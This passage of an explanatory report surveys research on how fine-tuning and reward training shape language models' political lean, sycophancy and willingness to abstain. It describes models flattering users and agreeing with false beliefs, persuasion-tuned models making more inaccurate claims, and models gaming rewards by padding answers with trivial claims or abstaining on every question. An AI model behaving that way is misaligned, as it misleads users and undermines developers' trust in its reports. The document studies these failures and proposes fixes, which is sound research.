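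Slanted examples can also affect a model's answers on subjects the examples don't mention. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on right-leaning answers about one topic at a time: crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race or science. They scored each model's stance from −1 (left) to +1 (right) and measured the typical shift on the other five topics. Training Llama 3.1 8B on crime shifted its stance on the other topics by 0.85, and training it on gender shifted its stance by 0.50.

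To find the cause, the researchers compared left-tuned and right-tuned copies of each model and looked for neurons (the network's small computing units) whose activity differed most. About 4% of neurons stood out on all six topics. Copying these neurons' activity from a right-tuned model into the original model moved its answers to the right on every topic. The proposed fix, InhibitFT, freezes these neurons so that fine-tuning can't change them.

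For Llama 3.1 8B, freezing these neurons reduced the average shift on other topics from 0.63 to 0.42, or by about a third. Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of about 20%, which appears to refer to the drop of 0.21 points on their scale. The reduction ranged from about half after training on crime to 8% after training on science. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't help.

Some of this spread is unsurprising because the topics overlap. One of the crime questions, for example, is whether the justice system treats Black people less fairly than white people. The test prompts also included an instruction to write from a "leaning perspective", so the shifts might be smaller in ordinary conversation. Still, a developer that tries to correct a left-leaning model by fine-tuning it on right-leaning answers about the minimum wage should check whether the model's answers on immigration also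 shift.

### When examples are enough

Examples work best when a developer can write the right answer in advance and that answer would be right for any model. For instance, they can teach a model to use a calm tone, or to report the evidence on the minimum wage before giving the arguments on each side.

"I don't know" is the right answer only for a model that lacks the fact, so the developer has to redo the labels for each new model. Gekhman and colleagues had to run their model more than 15 million times to sort one dataset. Long answers are even harder to label, because a good biography of a little-known person, for example, would include only what the model knows. Kang and colleagues point out that such custom-made examples are expensive to collect. Training with a reward avoids this work by scoring whatever the model writes.

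However, a reward can strengthen only behavior that the model already produces. When Jha and colleagues gave the IBM model the option to abstain on mathematics problems, it did so 0.03% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raised its correct answers from 46% to 66%, but it never learned to abstain, even though abstaining earned a higher reward than a wrong answer. In another run, they first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but correct answers also fell, from 46% to 35%. The random examples couldn't teach the model when to abstain, but they made it abstain often enough for the reward to have an effect.

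Political balance may also need a reward because each example shows the model one good answer, while a reward can be based on how the model's own answers to two opposing requests compare.

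## What human feedback rewards

To train with a reward, a developer needs a way to score answers. Software can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but not whether a reply about the minimum wage is helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the score on people's preferences. This training generally makes a chatbot more useful, but people may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with accuracy or balance.

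### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually begins with a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. It has three steps:

1. The model writes at least two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices. This is usually a language model adapted to output a single number, the reward *r*.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot's model to write answers with a higher reward.

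Most developers base the second step on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

*P*(A preferred to B) = *e*^*r*(A) ÷ (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

The reward model's prediction of which answer raters will prefer depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Suppose a user writes, "Any increase in the minimum wage destroys jobs, doesn't it?" Answer A agrees, while answer B explains that many studies find few or no job losses from modest increases. If 60 of 100 raters choose A, the reward model can match that split by scoring A ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than B.

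The third step maximizes:

average reward − (1/β) × KL

KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from where they started. The penalty discourages the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. A larger β weakens the penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exact solution to this problem, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e*^(β*r*).

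In the example, every unit of β therefore multiplies the odds of answer A by 1.5. If the model had to choose between A and B, and initially chose A 20% of the time, the results would be:

| β | Odds of A multiplied by | Chance of A after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 94% |

A modest majority of raters can thus make the model almost always give the answer they prefer. If 60 raters had chosen the correction instead, the chance of A would have fallen to 0.4% at β = 10. Real training only approximates this solution.

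### Why raters reward agreement

Neither formula contains a term for truth or balance, so the formulas reward these qualities only if raters prefer accurate, balanced answers. But raters often can't check what they read. If one answer gives a birthday and the other says "I don't know", the birthday may look more helpful even if it is invented. A confident, fluent account of the minimum wage has a similar advantage over a hesitant one.

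Among the behaviors that human feedback rewards, researchers have paid most attention to agreeing with the user. They call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

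"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from raters. GPT-4 labeled each pair of answers on 23 features, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer the rater chose. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of the rater's choice. But raters also favored truthful answers, and no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

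The way an answer corrects a user also affects its score. Sharma and colleagues wrote answers to 266 misconceptions and scored them with the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. A persuasive sycophantic answer outscored a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer outscored them 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

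In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue that human preferences explain less than this suggests, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They graded answers in three sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

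The gaps behind these averages vary widely, however. When users made moral claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes ratings more sycophantic, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that support it. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

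Even a small average preference for agreeing replies can make a model more sycophantic once training amplifies it. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the results more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. Sharma and colleagues had similarly found that stronger optimization increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

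Raters might reward answers about immigration that agree with the user, whether the user is conservative or liberal. A model trained on their choices could look politically balanced on average while giving each user a one-sided answer.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement. In the minimum-wage example, that penalty would be 0.41, exactly the advantage the raters gave answer A, and the chance of A would stay at 20%. Agreement is hard to detect reliably because users often only hint at their beliefs, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

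Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers used criteria for 20 values to train copies of a small Llama model, and trained other copies with criteria that favored the opposite of each value. The copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained to show the opposites. The gap ran in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random had mixed effects.

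### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose a frank answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main reward but loses by 2 points on user ratings. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, even though the scores are the same.

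OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because, much like the new reward, it measured whether users liked the answers.

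OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to block a release over problems such as hallucination or deception even if user trials looked good. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation of the cause without the model's training data and rewards.

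OpenAI also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested a similar setup, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The profiles were synthetic, so these numbers don't show how often the problem occurs in real products.

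### Training for warmth or persuasion

Users may give a thumbs-up to a friendly answer whether or not it is correct. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether friendliness itself has a cost. They rewrote chatbot answers in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on them. Wrong answers then became more common on all four sets of questions:

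| Questions | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

The average increase in error rate was 7.4 points, rising to 11 when users stated a false belief and 11.9 when they expressed sadness. To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests could miss the problem.

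*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on political conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. For every turn of a new conversation, a Llama model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This moved people's opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning the same models on examples of persuasive conversations, instead of using the reward model, raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not significantly increase persuasion.

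Hackenburg and colleagues found a much larger difference between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about its training to show whether human feedback was responsible.

Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims of any kind. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. Under the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged about 6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. Rewarding a model for persuading people may therefore encourage it to make more claims than it can get right.

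### Political lean in reward models

A reward model can also give higher scores to one political side's positions. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three public reward models, all trained on ordinary preference data, gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

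The researchers then trained new reward models solely to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, covering science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts, with three sizes of the Pythia base model. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still favored left-leaning statements, and larger models usually did so more strongly.

The lean varied by topic. The table below combines the coefficients from the statistical analysis. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

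| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The raters' politics could explain some of the lean in the models trained on preferences, but can't directly explain the lean in the other models, because those learned from labels of true and false.

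An imbalance of political topics in the truthfulness data is also an unlikely cause. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and Fulay and colleagues removed the political examples they found before training. They also checked for differences in style, such as false statements containing "not" more often, by training a simple model that was given only three-word sequences. Style might explain the lean that came from training on the everyday facts, but not the lean from the other three datasets.

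The truthfulness models may also lean left because left-leaning statements are true more often. This is plausible for climate change, where many left-leaning statements rest on well-established science. But if it were the main cause, the models should lean left most on the topics with the clearest evidence. Instead, they leaned more than three times as far left on labor unions as on climate change, and they leaned right on the death penalty, which is largely a moral question.

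The lean may instead come from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma, Google's family of open models, scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. One developer had trained reward models on both families with the same preference data, yet the Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variations of "Love". The base models showed the same difference before any preference training. The difference persisted in reward models trained for the study with identical data and settings.

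A political lean could pass from base model to reward model in the same way as nonpartisan preferences for freedom or love. Fulay and colleagues built their truthfulness models on Pythia, whose training data leaned left by Ceron and colleagues' count. Learning to reward true statements may have taught these models to reward whatever resembled the claims in Pythia's data. This would fit the results better than the other explanations, but nobody has shown it. A direct test would be to take base models whose training data differed in political content and train them on the same truthfulness data.

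The left-wing lean is less clear when measured in other ways. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores that seven reward models gave to survey answers with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. The scores most closely matched the opinions of people from the South and people with less formal education. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference from Fulay and colleagues' results, since both studies tested UltraRM and a reward model from OpenAssistant. Elle treated the scores as a spread of opinions across all the answers to a question, which could favor groups whose own opinions are widely spread. Fulay and colleagues checked only which of two opposing statements scored higher.

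### Rewards that developers can read and adjust

An ordinary reward model gives a single number, so a developer can't see whether an answer scored well because it was accurate, friendly or left-leaning. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, replaced that number with a sum of separate scores:

reward = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 items, such as overstating certainty, arguing for liberal positions and arguing for conservative ones. They used 89 of these in their experiments. Three open models, from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, each scored and ranked a set of answers, and the researchers calculated the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings.

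The reward based on the Gemma model's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see this mistake, which would have been hard to find in an ordinary reward model, and change the weight. Penalizing sycophancy made all three models more consistent when they rated the same text for users who liked it and users who didn't. The improvement extended to arguments, even though the training examples included only poems and mathematical solutions.

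Political lean was just as adjustable. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, all three models moved to the right, including on topics that weren't in the training data. Across the settings tested, the models covered about as wide a political range as the existing chatbots used for comparison. A developer could use these weights to move a model toward the political middle or away from it.

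The researchers also measured how bias passes from raters to a finished model by changing some of the preference labels on job recommendations to favor gender stereotypes, such as steering women toward jobs held mostly by women. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the models trained with them, whose recommendations became more stereotyped as the researchers changed more labels. Those models also recommended more stereotypical movies, although their training didn't include movies. With the itemized reward, recommendations changed little. It had an item for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender should get which job, so it had little ability to learn the stereotype.

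That protection would be weaker for politics, because the items score liberal and conservative arguments separately. Raters who favored one side could still shift those weights, though a developer could see the shift and reverse it.

Gaebler and colleagues used a mild form of training, in which they picked the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set and fine-tuned the model on it. Reinforcement learning optimizes for high scores much more strongly, so the model might learn to exploit errors in the scoring or to behave in undesirable ways that none of the items cover.

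## Rewarding accuracy and admitted ignorance

Human raters can reward accuracy only when they notice it. But many factual questions have known answers, so a developer can score a model's responses against those instead of asking raters which response they prefer. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It has worked well for mathematics and code, but it can make a model hallucinate more if "I don't know" gets the same score as a wrong answer.

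### Eight answers to one question

Many experiments of this kind use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. It has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A checker, usually another language model that can see the correct answer, gives each one a reward.
3. The training software calculates each answer's advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group.
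4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. As in RLHF, a KL penalty limits how far the model drifts.

The formula for the advantage is:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model responds to a question about an obscure politician eight times. It answers correctly once, abstains three times and answers incorrectly four times. A two-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, while a three-way reward gives 0 for an abstention.

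| | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| Group's mean reward | −0.75 | −0.375 |
| Standard deviation | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Advantage of the correct answer | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| Advantage of each abstention | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | −0.38 | −0.90 |

Training with the two-way reward discourages abstentions exactly as much as wrong answers, while training with the three-way reward makes both the correct answer and the abstentions more likely.

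The three-way reward favors abstaining only when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, because an abstention earns 0 and the group's mean must be negative for 0 to beat it. If the group had four correct answers and one wrong one, each abstention would have an advantage of −0.54. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same rule as a threshold: the model gains by answering if more than half of its attempts are correct. As with announced penalties in benchmarks, a developer can move this threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. A reward of +0.5 raises it to 75%, and one of −0.5 lowers it to 25%.

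### What the three-way reward achieved

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared the two rewards on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of questions that come with web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents. The prompt always told the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Llama's results on CRAG with retrieval were:

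| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Models trained with the two-way reward gave the most correct answers but almost never abstained. The three-way reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points but halved the number of wrong answers. The version of R-Tuning that replaces answers with "I don't know" reduced wrong answers by much less. RLHF helped a little on CRAG with retrieval, but without retrieval it raised Llama's average error rate across the four benchmarks from 53.1% to 57.8%.

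The three-way reward reduced wrong answers for both models and in both settings. These are averages across the four benchmarks:

| Model and setting | Wrong, before → after | Correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, with retrieval | 54.1% → 18.8% | 37.7% → 44.4% |
| Llama, without retrieval | 53.1% → 20.5% | 32.1% → 31.0% |
| Qwen, with retrieval | 46.5% → 14.6% | 38.6% → 37.6% |
| Qwen, without retrieval | 61.4% → 12.9% | 22.7% → 18.6% |

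Wei and colleagues scored each method by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones. TruthRL scored highest in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, benchmark and setting. R-Tuning scored slightly higher in the other two, both for Qwen without retrieval, by abstaining on at least three-quarters of the questions.

Several results suggest that this model had learned something about which questions it could answer, and wasn't just abstaining more often. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward got nearly all of them wrong. On school mathematics problems, which weren't in the training data, this model abstained on only 2.7% and answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than before training. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of the same problems.

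Changing the reward for an abstention had roughly the effect expected from the thresholds. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 cut wrong answers on CRAG from 19.4% to 15.8%, but also cut correct answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. Lowering it to −0.5 increased wrong answers to 26.9% and raised accuracy by only about one point.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions it had failed to answer correctly in 256 attempts before training. This reduced the score from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the labels identifying these questions became outdated as the model improved, whereas GRPO compares new answers throughout training.

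The gains were smaller for a larger model. On CRAG, training reduced Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers from 26.4% to 17.3%. That was lower than GPT-5's 24.7%, though GPT-5 had a slightly better overall score because it answered more questions correctly.

### An all-or-nothing reward for long answers

A biography or an explanation of the minimum wage has no single entry in an answer key. Chen and colleagues, who compared training on examples with a graded accuracy reward, also designed a reward that checks a whole answer against web pages. They call it a binary retrieval-augmented reward. It works as follows:

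1. Before training, the researchers collect up to ten web pages for each prompt and drop prompts with fewer than three.
2. The model writes an answer, and the software retrieves the eight most relevant passages from those pages.
3. A second model looks for contradictions between the passages and the answer.
4. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.

The graded reward was the share of an answer's claims that the web pages supported. Here are the results for Qwen3-8B, where higher is better in the last three rows:

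| Measure | Before | All-or-nothing reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 27.6% | 42.3% |
| AlpacaEval (general helpfulness) | 54.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 18.7 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 62.2 | 59.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward cut the rate of wrong claims in long answers by 39.3% and left general skills, including mathematics and coding, almost unchanged. The graded reward made open-ended answers clearly worse.

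This difference arises because a model can raise the graded reward by adding easy claims to its answer. If seven of an answer's ten claims are supported, adding ten trivial but true claims raises the reward from 0.7 to 0.85. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with the graded reward added irrelevant facts and replaced details with vague statements. Under the all-or-nothing reward, extra true claims can't make up for a false one.

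A model can still avoid contradictions by writing very little. When the KL penalty was too weak, the all-or-nothing reward produced short, uninformative answers. With a stronger penalty, the model mostly left out wrong claims. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same reward as a correct answer. In the eight-answer example, the correct answer and the three abstentions would each have an advantage of +1, and the wrong answers would each have −1. This reward doesn't discourage a model from abstaining on everything, so the method relies on the KL penalty to preserve correct answers. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

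These safeguards were enough in their experiments. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which are mostly about obscure people and things, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When required to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

### When a model stops answering

Other researchers have had less success with rewards for abstaining. Jha and colleagues gave two small models the same medical exam questions and varied the reward for abstaining. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1.

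| Reward for abstaining | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 100% | 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, but the difference between the models is large. Much of it makes sense given each model's accuracy before training. Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, which is below the 50% threshold when abstaining earns a reward of 0. If it couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, abstaining on everything would have earned it the most reward. Qwen started at 67.5%, which is above the 65% threshold even when abstaining earns +0.3. A reward that works for one model can therefore lead another to abstain on every question.

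But a model can also stop answering even when answering would earn more reward. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained search agents, which are models that run several searches before they answer. They gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for an abstention, so answering earned more on average whenever an agent had more than a 5% chance of being right. The agent trained with this reward abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right, while one trained without an abstention reward got 49.3% right.

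*KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) calls this the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct ones. In those groups, an abstention has a positive advantage if it earns any more than an error. The size of the difference doesn't matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 whether it earns 0.05 or 1 more than an error. That would explain why such a small reward had such a large effect on the search agents.

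In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, Llama 3.1 8B soon abstained on every question. All the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so no answer had an advantage and the model could learn nothing more from the reward.

### Why the KL penalty may not prevent it

A developer might expect the KL penalty to pull the model back towards answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, prove that it can fail to do so. In their simplified model of training, a language model first decides whether to answer, with probability *p*. Both the push from the reward and the pull from the KL penalty are multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*):

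| Chance of answering, *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 |

As the model stops answering, the two forces weaken together, and the penalty becomes too weak to restore the old behavior. Che and colleagues show that this collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, the model chooses between answering and abstaining during training, and its decisions on different questions depend on shared settings. Because the settings are shared, learning to abstain on hard questions also makes the model abstain on easy ones.

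Under the three-way reward, a model that gets 40% of its answers right and 60% wrong earns an average of −0.2, while a model that answers nothing earns 0. If training turned the first model into the second, a developer watching only the average reward would see an improvement.

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions held back from training, the median chance of answering fell from 100% to 0.8% or less within ten training steps in all three runs. The model still got at least 94% of them right when the researchers required it to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, the median stayed at 100%. In a single run with a 7B model, the chance of answering also collapsed within ten steps, but the model began answering again after more than 6,000.

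The same analysis found that GRPO can cancel the effect of a carefully chosen penalty. Suppose a wrong answer loses three points, so that a model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. Once the model rarely answers, a typical group might contain seven abstentions and one answer. That answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty's size. Training then encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, even though the penalty was meant to make it abstain below 75%.

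These results seem to conflict with TruthRL, which used GRPO and the three-way reward without a collapse. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL deducts one point for an error, so GRPO has no larger penalty to cancel. They also suggest that answering every question may not have lost points on TruthRL's training data, especially with retrieval. This second explanation is less convincing without retrieval, where the two-way version of Llama answered every CRAG question and got 57.2% wrong. The three-way version still answered 38.7% correctly, only 1.4 points below the untrained model. Perhaps it could separate easy questions from hard ones better than the simplified theory allows. Che and colleagues built their question mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, so their experiments don't show how often collapse would occur in ordinary training.

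### Repairs

Gao and colleagues' remedy, KARL, changes the reward according to whether the model seems to know the answer. If at least one answer in the group is correct, abstentions earn −1, the same as wrong answers. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use an ordinary reward for correct answers only, which gives the model time to improve before it learns to abstain. In the second, all of them use the new reward.

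They compared it with other rewards using Llama 3.1 8B and NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google searches:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Correct answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL recovered many of the correct answers that the three-way reward had lost, but it also made more errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are weighted against correct answers. If each error cancels out one correct answer, KARL scores slightly higher than the three-way reward for Llama (26.0 points against 23.4) but lower for Qwen2.5 7B (2.1 points against 6.8). Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models because they use a reliability score from earlier research that penalizes a model more heavily for abstaining too much.

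KARL's test of knowledge can also count lucky guesses as knowledge. In the eight-answer example, it would conclude that the model knows the answer because one of the eight was right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, eight random guesses would include a correct one about 90% of the time.

The first stage needs a mixture of rewards. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers throughout that stage, the model completely stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues had the same problem with mathematics questions.

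Zhang and colleagues fixed their search agents by setting a separate abstention reward for each question. They measured the share of attempts at the question, *p*, that an earlier version of the agent got right. The basic reward for abstaining is 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. If the agent answers a question correctly 30% of the time, abstaining earns 0.70 at γ = 1 but only 0.21 at γ = 0.2. They lower the reward further if the agent abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions.

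For an agent that had first learned to search from examples, the best setting raised accuracy on the questions it attempted from 55.9% to 66.2%. The share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. The method also prevented the collapse in an agent that started without those examples. Zhang and colleagues warn that it could teach an agent to abstain more on subjects it knows poorly, such as minority cultures, so people asking about those subjects would get fewer answers.

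Pan and colleagues adjust the advantage instead of the reward, adding 1 − 2*p* to each abstention's advantage, where *p* is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. In the eight-answer example, one of five attempts was correct, so an abstention's advantage rises from 0.54 to 1.14. Adding the same 0.6 to each abstention's reward would also change the group's mean and standard deviation, and the correct answer's advantage would fall from 1.98 to 1.34. The measured benefit was modest. In a single training run, the method beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions.

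Che and colleagues propose the largest change, which is to remove abstention from training. The model has to answer every question and also report its confidence, *c*, from 0 to 1. Its reward is:

reward = 2 × *Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

Here *Y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of calibration. A model minimizes it on average by reporting its true chance of being right.

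The formula needs the first term because a model could otherwise raise its score by answering badly on purpose. Without it, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 would average 0.79, while a model that is always wrong and reports 0 would average 1. With it, the first model averages 1.39 and the second still averages 1.

The product then shows an answer only if the reported confidence exceeds a threshold. A developer could use a low threshold for the meaning of an acronym and a high one for the weight limit of an elevator, without retraining the model. On the mixture of questions that had caused the collapse, the 1.5B model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activations and haven't tested whether the method works when the model states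 its confidence in words.

A bare "I don't know" may not help the user much, even when it is the right response. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward for responses to questions that can't be answered as asked. The reward depends on whether the model declines to answer and how well it then clarifies the problem.

### Errors in the checker

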